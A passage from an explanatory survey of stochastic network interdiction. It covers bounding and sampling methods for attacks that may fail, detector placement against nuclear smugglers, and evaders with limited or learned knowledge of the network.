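| Both attacks fail | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the first succeeds | 0 and 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second succeeds | 10 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both succeed | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |
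| Average | 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 1 |

A network with the average capacities carries 5 units of flow, twice the true expected flow. With average penalties, each unit that arrives adds 1 to the operator's total and its penalties subtract 1, so the operator can do no better than 0.

Jensen's inequality explains both errors. The average of a function's values is at most its value at the average input if the function is concave, meaning its graph bends downward, and at least that value if the function is convex, meaning its graph bends upward.

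Maximum flow is a concave function of the capacities. Averaging the best flows from each scenario gives a valid flow in the network with average capacities, so that network can carry at least the average of the maximum flows. It can often carry more, because averaging combines capacities that never exist at the same time. In the second outcome in the table, the second arc survives but is useless, and in the third the same is true of the first arc. The average network includes some capacity on both arcs, which together form a working route.

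The penalty version is convex in the penalties. The same flows are available in every scenario, and only the penalties differ. An operator who faces the average penalties must choose one flow, while an operator who sees the actual penalties can choose the best flow for each outcome and so does at least as well on average. Sending 10 units regardless of the outcome earns 10, 0, 0 and −10 in the four cases, for an average of 0. An operator who sees the outcome sends nothing in the last case, which raises the average to 2.5.

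So for any plan, average penalties give a lower bound on the expected flow and average capacities give an upper bound. Neither bound alone is a safe way to choose a plan. In the example with the side road, average capacities give a flow of 7 for attacking the side road and one main arc, and 9 for attacking both main arcs, although the second plan is actually better.

### Splitting the outcomes

The bounds improve if the planner averages over smaller groups of scenarios. In the earlier example of two arcs in series, the planner can separate the scenarios where the attack on the first arc succeeds from those where it fails.

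If the attack on the first arc succeeds, that arc has capacity 0 and the second has an average capacity of 5, so the flow is 0. The penalty version also gives 0, because the first arc alone carries a penalty of 1 per unit. If the attack fails, the capacities are 10 and 5, so the flow is 5. In the penalty version, the first arc then has no penalty and the second has a penalty of 0.5 per unit, so sending 10 units gives 5. Each case has probability one half, so both bounds are now 2.5, which is the true value. The second arc's outcome is still averaged, but this no longer causes an error.

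The sequential approximation algorithm does this repeatedly. It divides the scenarios into groups, which Cormican calls cells, and works as follows:

1. Put all the scenarios in one cell.
2. Calculate the average penalties within each cell, and find the plan that minimizes the probability-weighted sum of the operator's earnings across the cells. This minimum is a lower bound on the expected flow of every plan.
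3. Keep that plan, and calculate its maximum flow with the average capacities in each cell. The weighted sum is an upper bound on the plan's expected flow, and so on the best expected flow.
4. Stop if the lower bound is close enough to the best upper bound so far. Otherwise, split the cell with the largest probability-weighted gap according to whether one particular attack succeeds, and return to step 2.

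The algorithm must minimize the lower bound over all plans, because that bound has to hold for every plan. It needs only one plan to compute the upper bound, although it could minimize that bound too.

In the side-road example with two attacks, the algorithm's first round selects the plan of attacking both main arcs, which has a lower bound of 0 + 4 = 4 and an upper bound of 5 + 4 = 9. The algorithm then splits on the first main arc. Both bounds for this plan become 6.5, while the plan of attacking the side road and one main arc has a lower bound of 7. The algorithm stops after two rounds with the best plan.

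Medal and Affar (2024), in *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities*, prove that, for a fixed plan, splitting a cell never loosens either bound. Their result is for an operator who minimizes costs, so average capacities give the lower bound and average penalties give the upper bound. Their rule for choosing which arc to split on is to try every arc whose outcome is still open in that cell and choose the one that leaves the smallest gap.

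Refining bounds by dividing up the outcomes was already an established technique in stochastic programming. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* cites work on bounding expectations by Madansky (1959) and by Huang, Ziemba and Ben-Tal (1977). Jensen's inequality normally gives only one of the two bounds. The classic bound on the other side requires checking extreme combinations of the uncertain quantities, and there can be far too many of these. The penalty version avoids this by turning a concave problem into an equivalent convex one, so each bound needs only a single average.

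### How much work it takes

Cormican tested the algorithm on a grid of 100 nodes and 180 arcs, with 84 arcs open to attack and a success probability of one half for each. An IBM RISC/6000 workstation produced these results:

| Budget | Possible full-budget plans | Rounds | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 95,284 | 8 | 24 seconds |
| 6 | about 406 million | 31 | 24 minutes 35 seconds |

Doubling the budget multiplied the solution time by about 62. When attacks were certain to work, Benders decomposition solved the same grid with a budget of 6 in 5 seconds, on a slower computer. But if each round split one cell in two, the last round used only 31 cells instead of 2^84 scenarios. The 1998 article reports successful results on networks of about the same size, with over 100 nodes and 80 arcs open to attack. Cormican handled far more nodes, 3,200, when attacks were certain to work.

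At both budgets, the best plan differed by one arc from the plan that assumes every attack succeeds. Cormican doesn't give the expected flow for that second plan, so readers can't tell how much an interdictor would have lost by ignoring the risk of failure.

Cormican compares the best expected flow with the flow calculated from average capacities. With a budget of 3, the two values are 162.5 and 165, which differ by less than 2%. With a budget of 6, the thesis gives 130 and 180. The 180 can't be right if both runs used the same network, because an interdictor with six attacks could make only the best three and reduce the flow to 165. The correct figure must lie between 130 and 165, so the error is at most 35, not 50. Cormican concludes that the error grows with the budget, which is plausible but depends on the doubtful 180.

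Sanchez and Wood (2001) gave better evidence in an earlier version of the talk, where they applied the two bounds without splitting to a grid of 102 nodes and 310 arcs. Each attack had a 0.9 chance of success.

| Budget | Estimated flow under the best plan | Gap between the two bounds | Gap as a share of that flow | Plans that might be best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 129.3 | 9.6 | 7% | 6 |
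| 7 | 103.3 | 10.2 | 10% | 20 |
| 8 | 79.6 | 10.2 | 13% | 27 |
| 9 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 19% | 41 |

As a share of the flow, the gap grows steadily with the budget. The bounds still rule out all but a few dozen plans, because a plan can't be the best if its lower bound exceeds another plan's upper bound. Sanchez and Wood then used random sampling to choose among the rest. Their method would probably have worked less well on Cormican's tests, because averages are least informative when success and failure are equally likely.

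Many scenarios also have the same effect on the flow, so a model can merge them without approximation. Haus, Michini and Laumanns (2017), in *Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty*, give an example with 24 arcs open to attack, which has nearly 17 million scenarios but only 10 different maximum flow values. For each value, they build a compact diagram that follows the arcs one at a time and merges branches as soon as their remaining possibilities are identical. The resulting integer program is exact, and the planner can change the budget or the success probabilities without rebuilding the diagrams. But the researchers found these programs harder to solve than they had expected with the solvers they tried.

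### What the model assumes

The basic model assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which matters a lot for backup attacks. In the example with two arcs in series, suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and both attacks succeed in good weather and fail in bad. Each attack still has a success probability of one half, but the expected flow is now 5 instead of 2.5, and the second attack achieves nothing. If instead exactly one of the two attacks succeeded every time, with each equally likely to be the one, the expected flow would be 0. The two averages gave these same values, 5 and 0. The unsplit bounds depend only on each attack's own probability, so they hold however the outcomes are related, and this example can reach both.

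Medal and Affar suggest that once the model fixes the location and severity of a common cause such as a storm, it may be reasonable to treat the remaining damage to each arc as independent. Cormican also expected the algorithm to extend to some kinds of dependence, but left this out of the thesis.

The model also needs the success probabilities as inputs. Sanchez and Wood's slide on this assumption reads "Weaponeers know this stuff!", followed by "Well…", which suggests some doubt. An error can matter more when one attack serves as a backup for another. If the true probability in the series example is 0.4 rather than 0.5, the expected flow is 3.6, which is 44% higher than planned. The model also fixes each probability in advance, regardless of the resources each side commits. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) instead lets the chance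 of destroying an arc depend on the number of attacks and on how well the defender has hardened the arc.

The operator is assumed to see which attacks succeeded before choosing routes. The highway with the two parallel bridges carries 10 truckloads a day. If the interdictor attacks both bridges and each attack independently succeeds with probability one half, an operator who sees the damage uses whichever bridge is standing, and the expected flow is 7.5 truckloads. An operator who had to dispatch the trucks before seeing the damage would lose every truck sent to a fallen bridge, and only 5 truckloads would get through on average, however the trucks were divided. A planner who wrongly assumes that the operator sees the damage will underestimate how much the attack reduces the flow.

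Finally, the objective is an average, which may be a poor guide to a single attack. In the series example the expected flow is 2.5, but the actual flow is either 0 or 10. *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction* (2017) addresses this for networks with uncertain capacities by replacing the expected flow with "flow-at-risk", a level that the maximum flow stays below with a chosen degree of confidence. In the series example, two attacks are not enough for an interdictor who must be 90% sure of stopping the traffic, since 10 truckloads still get through a quarter of the time.

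## How are problems with millions of outcomes solved?

Each arc where an attack may fail doubles the number of scenarios, so 22 such arcs give 2^22, or 4.2 million, and 253 give about 1.4 × 10^76. In a 2006 report, published in the journal *Networks* in 2008, Janjarassuk and Linderoth returned to the single integer program that Cormican and colleagues had dismissed. They improved its formulation and solved it for a random sample of the scenarios.

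### One program for every scenario

Cormican and colleagues envisioned a program with whole-number variables for both the attack and the operator's problem in every scenario. Janjarassuk and Linderoth showed that only the attack needs them. Once the attack and scenario are fixed, the operator faces an ordinary maximum flow problem, and a linear program gives its value.

For each scenario s, their program contains both the operator's flow problem, with flows x(e, s) and total F(s), and its dual, with labels α(i, s) and weights β(e, s). As before, I(e, s) is 1 if an attack on arc e would succeed in that scenario. The interdictor wants to

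> minimize Σ p(s) · F(s)
>
> subject to Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R and, in every scenario s,
>
> 0 ≤ x(e, s) ≤ u(e) · (1 − I(e, s) · y(e)) for every arc e,
>
> β(e, s) ≥ α(j, s) − α(i, s) for every arc e from node i to node j,
>
> F(s) = Σ u(e) · (1 − I(e, s) · y(e)) · β(e, s),

with flow in equal to flow out between the source and the sink, labels of 0 at the source and 1 at the sink, and no negative weights.

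The equation for F(s) forces it to equal the maximum flow. This is needed because the interdictor wants F(s) to be as low as possible, and the flow constraints alone would let the operator send too little. The left-hand side of the equation is the value of a feasible flow, which can't be more than the maximum flow, and the right-hand side is the value of a dual solution, which can't be less. The two sides can therefore be equal only at the maximum flow.

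The equation also contains the product of y(e) and β(e, s). The remedy this time is to replace the product with a new variable w(e, s) and require

> w(e, s) ≤ y(e), w(e, s) ≤ β(e, s) and w(e, s) ≥ β(e, s) + y(e) − 1.

Without an attack, y(e) is 0 and the first inequality makes w(e, s) zero. With an attack, y(e) is 1 and the other two make w(e, s) equal to β(e, s). This trick needs an upper limit on β(e, s), and a loose one would weaken the relaxation. For maximum flow the limit is 1, for the same reason that a penalty of 1 is enough.

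The flow variables are not strictly necessary. The interdictor's problem and the dual are both minimizations, so the dual half alone gives the same answer. It amounts to Wood's program repeated for every scenario.

On a grid of 7 rows and 5 columns with 22 arcs open to attack, the full program still has about 400 constraints per scenario, or 1.7 billion in total. With a sample of 500 scenarios, the commercial solver CPLEX took 23 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent solving the relaxation. In all ten samples tested, the relaxation already assigned a whole attack or none to every arc, so branch and bound was not needed. On a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns, this happened in 40% of the 500-scenario samples.

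That is better than expected, given how far off the relaxation of Wood's program can be. Every attack in the tests used one unit of the budget, so the worst case, a road that needs slightly more than the whole budget to attack, did not arise. The obstacle was the size of the linear program.

### Splitting the work between computers

The scenarios share only the attack variables, so for any fixed attack the program splits into one maximum flow problem per scenario, which different computers can solve at the same time. The L-shaped method uses this separation.

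Its master problem has an estimate θ(s) of the flow in each scenario. As in Benders decomposition, each flow x that the operator has already sent, with total F, gives a constraint, except that only successful attacks now count. The master problem is to

> minimize Σ p(s) · θ(s)
>
> subject to θ(s) ≥ F − Σ I(e, s) · x(e) · y(e) for every flow x found so far in scenario s
>
> and Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R.

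Cormican averaged these constraints into one per round. Janjarassuk and Linderoth used a separate constraint for every scenario, which makes the master problem larger but keeps more of the information from each round.

They also ran the method in two phases. In the first, they dropped the whole-number requirement, which made each master problem an easy linear program. In the second, they restored the requirement and continued with the most useful constraints from the first phase. The second phase was often very short. On the 7 by 5 grid, the first phase took 10 to 13 rounds on average, and many samples needed no second phase.

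The computations used idle time on about 40 machines at Lehigh University, with clock speeds from 400 MHz to 2.4 GHz. A machine could become unavailable whenever someone else needed it, so the reported times are rough, and the same problem could take ten times longer on one run than on another.

### Why the sampled answer is too low

Sample average approximation replaces the full set of scenarios with N randomly drawn ones and finds the plan with the lowest average flow over that sample. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of expected flow for a plan chosen before sampling, but it tends to be too low for the plan that looks best in the sample, because the search is more likely to pick plans whose average flow is lower in the sample than over all scenarios.

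Suppose two parallel roads each have capacity 10, and the interdictor has one attack, which succeeds with probability one half. Attacking either road leaves an expected flow of 15. In a single sampled scenario, there is a three-quarters chance that an attack would succeed on at least one road. The interdictor then picks a road where the attack succeeds, and the flow is 10. Otherwise it is 20. The sampled answer therefore averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5. With two scenarios the average is about 13.1, and it approaches 15 as the sample grows.

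Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* that, for minimization problems in general, the expected optimal value of the sampled problem is never above the true optimum and never moves further from it as the sample grows.

A planner can use this bias to estimate a lower bound on the true optimum by drawing several independent samples, solving each one, and averaging the optimal values. To estimate an upper bound, the planner takes the plans from those samples and estimates how much flow each one actually leaves, since no plan can leave less than the best one does. This second estimate needs fresh scenarios because a plan looks too good on the scenarios used to choose it.

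Janjarassuk and Linderoth drew ten samples of each size and tested each resulting plan on 100,000 new scenarios. They gave 95% confidence intervals for both averages. Each interval is the average of ten values plus or minus 2.26 · d/√10, where d is their standard deviation.

### How well it worked

The test networks were grids, with the source joined to every node in the first column and the sink to every node in the last. Horizontal arcs pointed forward, and vertical arcs pointed up or down at random. About 35% of the arcs were open to attack, each attack cost one unit, and each succeeded with probability 0.75. The two smallest grids below came from the 1998 article. These were the results for the largest sample tried on each grid:

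| Grid | Arcs open to attack | Budget | Sample size | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average time per sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 by 5 | 22 | 6 | 5,000 | 80.34 ± 0.45 | 80.14 ± 0.31 | 631 seconds |
| 4 by 9 | 24 | 6 | 5,000 | 10.89 ± 0.15 | 10.82 ± 0.16 | 502 seconds |
| 10 by 10 | 65 | 10 | 2,000 | 88.03 ± 0.41 | 88.09 ± 0.21 | 960 seconds |
| 20 by 20 | 253 | 20 | 500 | 182.38 ± 1.72 | 184.67 ± 3.28 | 21,254 seconds |

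On the first two grids the estimated lower bound is above the estimated upper bound. This is sampling error, and the intervals overlap comfortably.

Small samples produced good plans. On the 10 by 10 grid, plans based on 50 scenarios left an average flow of 88.75, less than 1% above the best value found. Larger samples mainly improved the lower bound, which is the evidence that the plans are good.

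A sample of 500 scenarios can stand in for 10^76 because it only has to rank the best plan above the others. For any one worse plan, the chance that the sample ranks it above the best falls exponentially as the sample grows, and the sample size needed to guard against all the worse plans grows only with the logarithm of their number. On the 20 by 20 grid there are about 2 × 10^29 ways to choose 20 arcs, and the natural logarithm of that is 68. The required sample size also depends on the variability of the flow, but not on the total number of scenarios. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, study these convergence rates and when to stop sampling. *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Programs with Integer Recourse* extends the exponential result to problems where the second player's decisions must also be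 whole numbers.

### Statistical bounds and guaranteed ones

Sampling gives bounds that hold only with a stated confidence, unlike the sequential approximation algorithm, whose bounds are certain to hold. Bayraksan and Morton (2009) point out in *Assessing Solution Quality* that the plan found by sampling may be only close to the best, and that the estimate of how close is itself subject to sampling error.

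This confidence also takes more computation, because the planner has to solve the problem repeatedly. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) describes a standard procedure that solves around 30 sampled problems to get a confidence interval for the gap between a plan and the optimum, and proposes an alternative that takes less computation.

Janjarassuk and Linderoth decline to compare their times directly with those of Cormican and colleagues, who took 23,970 seconds (6 hours 40 minutes) on one workstation to solve a problem of the 10 by 10 size to within 1%. A rough comparison is possible because, with 500 scenarios, the outer ends of Janjarassuk and Linderoth's two sampling intervals are also about 1% apart. Each sample took 210 seconds to solve and each plan another 22 minutes to check, so ten of each come to more than four hours on several dozen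 newer machines. Their method found a good plan quickly, but certifying it statistically did not clearly take less computation than the guarantee Cormican and colleagues obtained.

Most of those four hours were avoidable. For a plan with ten attacks, 2^10 = 1,024 maximum flow calculations give the expected flow exactly, with about 1% of the computation needed to check 100,000 random scenarios. The upper bound would then be certain, and only the lower bound would depend on sampling. The exact calculation stops saving time at around 17 attacks, so it would not help with the 20 attacks on the 20 by 20 grid, which have more than a million outcomes.

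Another advantage of sampling is that it needs only a way to draw scenarios, so attacks that tend to succeed or fail together are no harder to handle, though these tests didn't include such attacks. Janjarassuk and Linderoth also note that the same program can handle random capacities.

### An awkward budget

On the 10 by 10 grid, solving a sample of 2,000 scenarios took 16 minutes with a budget of 10, 6.6 hours with a budget of 15, and 34 minutes with a budget of 20. The bounds were also further apart with a budget of 15. Nearly all the extra time was spent on the master problem in the second phase, where a single integer program could take hours.

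Both symptoms suggest that many plans are almost tied at that budget, since near-ties let more plans look best by chance and make worse plans harder to rule out. If so, the difficulty matters less than the running times suggest, because any of the nearly tied plans would work almost as well as the best one. Samples of 100 scenarios took about three minutes and produced plans that left 78.26 on average, the same as plans from samples of 2,000.

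### Better samples

In an ordinary random sample of 100 scenarios, an attack with a success probability of 0.75 might succeed in 70 or 81 of them. Latin hypercube sampling makes it succeed in exactly 75 by randomly assigning 75 successes and 25 failures to the scenarios, separately for each arc.

In the example with two parallel roads, a Latin hypercube sample of two scenarios contains one success and one failure for each road. Attacking either road then leaves an average of exactly 15, and the bias disappears. The method helps less when the result depends on which attacks succeed together. Suppose the interdictor attacks two arcs in series, each with capacity 10. The average flow in the sample is 5 if both successes occur in the same scenario and 0 if they occur in different ones. The true expected flow is 2.5.

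In tests, Latin hypercube sampling produced large gains on some networks but not all. On the 7 by 5 grid with 50 scenarios, it improved the lower bound from 76.42 ± 4.24 to 79.82 ± 1.08. On the 10 by 10 grid with a budget of 10, a Latin hypercube sample of 200 gave a tighter lower bound than an ordinary sample of 2,000, in less than half the time. On the 4 by 9 grid with 50 scenarios, however, the average rose only from 9.96 to 10.00, while the true optimum was near 10.9. The method also did not make the hard integer programs at a budget of 15 easier to solve.

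### Rounding and fixing

Rounding the relaxation's solution can miss the best plan, even though the relaxation usually gives whole numbers for most arcs. Janjarassuk and Linderoth tried rounding on the 20 by 20 grid with 500 scenarios and a budget of 20. The relaxed solution had 13 arcs fully attacked and 14 partly attacked, so they took the 13 and added the seven with the largest fractions. This plan left a flow of about 195, while the optimum is probably below 184. Fractional attacks on several arcs can be alternative ways of hitting the same bottleneck, so rounding each arc separately may select parts of several plans without completing any of them.

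A slightly more careful approach worked much better. It fixed every arc that the relaxation had set to 0 or 1 and used the integer program to decide the rest. On the 10 by 10 grid with the awkward budget of 15, this left only eight undecided variables. The search finished in 31 minutes on an average of 98 processors and found a plan that leaves 78.03, as good as any the exact method had found.

They then used it on the 20 by 20 grid with 1,000 scenarios, a program with 4.6 million constraints and 2.8 million variables. Starting from the earlier solution with 500 scenarios, they found a plan in 64 minutes using an average of 134 processors. The plan leaves a flow of 182.60 ± 0.04. Judging by the lower bound from the earlier samples, this is within about 1% of the optimum, a good result for a shortcut that doesn't itself guarantee how close its plans are to the optimum.

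### What can be solved now

That 20 by 20 grid still seems to be the largest published test of the basic model, although today's solvers and computers could presumably handle larger grids. Later researchers have mostly worked on finding exact answers or on harder versions of the problem.

*Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* merges scenarios that have the same effect on the flow, which lets it handle the two small grids from 1998 exactly, without sampling. The 7 by 5 grid has 4.2 million scenarios but only 19 different flow values. Its merged program has 22,867 constraints and 5,133 variables, and took 5.9 seconds to build. The program for the 4 by 9 grid has only 1,771 constraints and 434 variables. Both programs are small but, as mentioned earlier, hard to solve.

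A single large program can also outperform decomposition when the number of scenarios is moderate. *Securing the Flow* (2026), which plans storage and shipping routes for energy supplies that may lose a chokepoint, found that solving a single program was faster than Benders decomposition with 729 scenarios. For the smuggling version of interdiction, *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (Towle and Luedtke, 2017) outperformed an advanced Benders method with a more compact single program.

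The problem becomes much harder when the interdictor can raise the chance of success by putting more effort into an attack. The scenario probabilities then depend on the plan, so a planner can't draw one sample in advance and use it for every plan. Medal and Affar solve this version exactly by adapting the idea of splitting groups of scenarios. In their tests, ℓ units of effort destroy an arc with probability ℓ/(ℓ + a), where a is the arc's resistance to attack.

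In the hardest setting tested, every arc away from the source and sink had an uncertain response to attack. On 7 by 7 grids with 168 such arcs, problems with a budget for two full-strength attacks of two units each took 2 seconds to solve on average, and those with a budget for four took 25 minutes. When a full-strength attack used three units instead of two, none of the five problems with a budget for four was solved within two hours. A single program listing every scenario solved none of the problems in this setting, even on 3 by 3 grids. However, the tests were easier than they look, because the formula for a made arcs less resistant on larger grids. On the 7 by 7 grids, a single unit of effort succeeded more than 90% of the time.

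Tezcan and Maass, in *Multi-Stage Network Interdiction with Decision-Dependent Success*, model repeated attacks over time, where the chance of success changes with each attempt on the same arc, for example from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.2. They build a tree of possible networks by removing or keeping one arc at a time. They stop branching when the source and sink are disconnected, since further losses can't reduce a flow of zero, or when a branch has lost as many arcs as the budget allows. On the 7 by 5 grid with a single period and a budget of 6, the budget rule alone would cut 4.2 million networks to 110,056, with no loss of accuracy. For larger problems, they can also merge branches whose probability can never exceed a chosen threshold, but this shortcut may miss the best plan.

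Kang and Bansal (2023), in *Distributionally Ambiguous Multistage Stochastic Integer and Disjunctive Programs*, study an interdictor who sees the random capacities as they unfold and chooses new targets at each stage. Ten possible outcomes at each of six stages make a million sequences. Their methods sample sequences instead of listing them all, and estimate the future flow that each set of destroyed arcs would leave. The estimate starts too low and rises as the methods add constraints, much as in Benders decomposition.

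## What if the planner does not know the adversary or trust the probabilities?

Sampling can handle a huge number of scenarios, but the planner must still supply the probabilities and predict how the opponent will respond. Customs officers rarely know where the next smuggler will start, and nobody has a reliable map of cocaine routes. Even a planner who trusts the probabilities may reject the plan with the lowest average flow, because it could still carry a small chance of disaster.

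### Placing detectors before the smuggler appears

The US Department of Energy and the Russian customs service worked together to catch nuclear smugglers at borders through the Second Line of Defense programme. This programme motivated the dissertation *Stochastic Network Interdiction: Models and Methods*, which studies where to put radiation detectors when the smuggler's route is unknown. Feng Pan, William Charlton and David Morton had formulated the basic model in 2003.

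The interdictor first installs detectors within a budget. The smuggler's origin and destination are then drawn at random from a list of possible pairs with known probabilities. The smuggler knows where the detectors are and takes the path with the best chance of getting through.

Write a(e) for the probability of crossing arc e undetected when it has no detector, and b(e) for the lower probability when it has one. Let y(e) be 1 if the interdictor puts a detector on arc e and 0 otherwise. The chance of evasion on a path P is the product over its arcs,

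> h(P, y) = Π a(e)^(1 − y(e)) · b(e)^y(e).

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that detection on one arc is independent of detection on another. If p(s, t) is the probability that the smuggler wants to go from s to t, the interdictor wants to

> minimize over y the sum Σ p(s, t) · (the largest h(P, y) over all paths P from s to t)
>
> subject to Σ r(e) · y(e) ≤ R.

Suppose a smuggler can reach a port by a northern or a southern route, each with two arcs. He can cross the northern arcs undetected with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the southern arcs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, so his chance of evasion is 0.72 in the north and 0.63 in the south. A detector halves the probability on its arc. One detector in the north reduces the chance there to 0.36, but the smuggler switches to the southern route, so his chance falls only to 0.63. One detector in the south leaves his chance at 0.72,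 because he takes the northern route anyway.

Now suppose the smuggler is equally likely to start from a second origin, which only the southern route serves, again with a 0.63 chance of evasion. A detector in the north leaves a 0.63 chance of evasion from either origin. A detector in the south leaves a 0.72 chance from the first origin and 0.315 from the second, for an average of about 0.52. The detector should now go in the south unless the probability of the first origin is above 78%.

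If the planner knows the origin and destination and no detector is perfect, this problem converts to Israeli and Wood's shortest-path problem. Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums. Each arc has a length of −log a(e), a detector adds a delay of log(a(e)/b(e)), and the smuggler's safest path is the shortest one. The conversion fails for a perfect detector, which would add an infinite delay. It also fails with several possible smugglers, because the planner must average the probabilities, not their logarithms.

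Nehme (2009), in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, adds uncertainty about the type and mass of the nuclear material and how well the smuggler has shielded it. Nehme shows that the problem is NP-complete even if only one country's border crossings can have detectors, because the planner must choose one plan for all the possible smugglers. If the planner could wait to see which smuggler appeared, the problem would be easy, even with detectors at the borders of both the origin and destination countries. Averaging the evasion probabilities from these easier problems gives a lower bound on the chance of evasion in the original problem, which Nehme uses to speed up branch and bound. One test case has 136 road crossings into the continental United States from Canada and Mexico.

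### Solving for hundreds of possible smugglers

The standard integer program has a variable π(i) for every node i in every scenario, which represents the smuggler's best chance of getting from node i to the destination. At the destination it is 1. For each arc e from node i to node j that could have a detector, the constraints are

> π(i) ≥ a(e) · π(j) − (a(e) − b(e)) · m(j) · y(e)
>
> and π(i) ≥ b(e) · π(j),

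where m(j) is the best chance from node j when there are no detectors anywhere. Without a detector, the upper constraint becomes π(i) ≥ a(e) · π(j). With one, it is no stricter than the lower constraint, because π(j) can't exceed m(j). The program therefore avoids multiplying π(j) by y(e), but it repeats all these variables and constraints for every scenario.

Towle and Luedtke noticed that much of this repetition is unnecessary. The best chance of getting from a given town to a given port doesn't depend on where the smuggler started, so all scenarios with the same destination can share one set of variables. The compact program has the same optimal value as the original, and their relaxations also have the same value. Scenarios can share variables only if the smugglers also face the same detection probabilities, so fewer can share them when shielding varies between smugglers, as in Nehme's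 version.

Their other method drops the node variables and requires the smuggler's chance in each scenario to be at least h(P, y) for every path P. There are too many paths to list, so the method adds constraints one at a time, as Benders decomposition does, whenever the chance calculated for a proposed plan is lower than the smuggler's actual chance on his best path. This works even when every scenario has its own detection probabilities.

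The function h is not linear, but each extra detector on a path reduces the smuggler's chance of evasion by less than the one before. In the example, a detector on one northern arc reduces the chance on that route by 0.36, and a second detector on the other arc reduces it by only another 0.18. Towle and Luedtke use these diminishing returns to derive tight linear constraints. If detectors are perfect, the constraint is simply that the smuggler's chance must be at least A · (1 − k), where A is the path's evasion probability without detectors and k is the number of detectors on it.

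They tested the methods on a network with 783 nodes, 2,586 arcs and 456 scenarios, in which 320 arcs could have detectors. Each setting had five test problems and a time limit of one hour. The times below are averages over the problems solved.

| Share of evasion chance left by a detector | Number of detectors | Standard program | Benders decomposition | Compact program | Path-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
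| One half | 60 | 1,892 seconds (3 of 5 solved) | 454 seconds | 34 seconds | 70 seconds |
| One tenth | 60 | none solved | 794 seconds | 639 seconds | 194 seconds |
| None | 60 | none solved | 1,142 seconds | 369 seconds | 375 seconds |
| One tenth | 90 | none solved | 1,269 seconds (2 of 5 solved) | 2,329 seconds (3 of 5 solved) | 1,498 seconds (3 of 5 solved) |

The compact program is the natural choice when it applies, because a planner can give it to an ordinary solver without writing a special algorithm. The path-based method is faster than Benders decomposition because it finds each constraint with one best-path calculation per destination, while Benders decomposition solves a linear program for every scenario.

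The data may be harder to get than the solution. The planner needs a probability for every origin and destination pair, and two evasion probabilities for every arc that might have a detector. Computing where to put sixty detectors takes minutes, but how well the placement works depends on how accurately the planner has guessed who the smugglers are.

### An opponent with the wrong map

So far, the smuggler has known the network as well as the planner does. In 2008, Bayrak and Bailey studied a shortest-path version with asymmetric information, in which the interdictor knows the true travel times and the evader has only limited knowledge of them. Write c(e) for the true time on arc e, g(e) for the evader's estimate, and d(e) for the delay that an attack adds, which both sides know. The interdictor wants to

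> maximize over y the true time Σ (c(e) + d(e) · y(e)) on the evader's path,
>
> where the evader picks the path with the smallest estimated time Σ (g(e) + d(e) · y(e)).

In the earlier example of roads that take 3, 4 and 6 hours, where an attack adds 5 hours, the best attack on a well-informed evader hits the 3-hour road. But if the evader thinks the 3-hour road takes 7 hours, he will never use it, so attacking it is pointless. The interdictor should attack the 4-hour road instead. The evader then compares estimates of 7, 9 and 6 hours and takes the 6-hour road.

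This plan is riskier because it depends on knowing what the evader believes. If he has learned about the 3-hour road, he gets through in 3 hours, and the interdictor would have done better to ignore his supposed mistake.

*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) studies an evader who estimates travel costs with a machine-learning model. It assumes that the interdictor can reconstruct the model from the same historical data. The evader can train the model to predict costs accurately or to choose good routes. The second approach, called decision-focused learning, usually leads to better decisions, but Hartmann and Naghizadeh found that it can make the evader easier to exploit.

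The example of the three roads shows why. Estimates of 3, 7 and 6 hours lead the evader to the right road when there is no attack, so a model that produces them has no training error. But if the 3-hour road is attacked, he takes the road estimated at 6 hours and misses the one estimated at 7, which actually takes 4. In the paper's experiments, training on networks with simulated attacks restored the advantage of decision-focused learning. Random attacks were good enough on small networks. On larger ones, using the worst attack for each training example can help, but finding each one means solving an NP-hard problem.

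The evader may also be wrong about the interdictor's plan. *Stochastic Network Interdiction: Models and Methods* covers smugglers who know only some detector locations or misjudge how well the detectors work. Nehme models a mix of visible and hidden detectors, which could represent decoys or secret upgrades.

Sometimes the interdictor lacks a complete map of the network. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) studies repeated crossings in which the interdictor learns about arcs by watching the evader use them. In each round, the interdictor blocks the most damaging set of arcs it knows about. Earlier work by Borrero and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, this policy eventually matches the policy of an interdictor with a complete map, provided the evader always takes the shortest open path.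 Ketkov and Prokopyev show that an evader who thinks ahead can do better by controlling what the interdictor learns. Finding the evader's best sequence of paths is NP-hard even with two rounds, but their heuristic consistently beat the shortest-path policy in tests.

### An opponent who moves partly at random

Bank robbers fleeing a city may have no time to find the best route and no idea where the roadblocks are. Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, model such an evader as a random walker who chooses each road from a junction with fixed probabilities, whatever the interdictor does. If Q(P) is the probability that the evader would follow path P to his destination, and d(e) is now the probability that a roadblock on arc e stops him, the chance of capture is

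> Σ Q(P) · (1 − Π (1 − d(e))),

where the sum is over all paths and the product is over the arcs of P with roadblocks. Listing the paths is unnecessary, because solving one system of linear equations, with an equation for each node, gives the same number.

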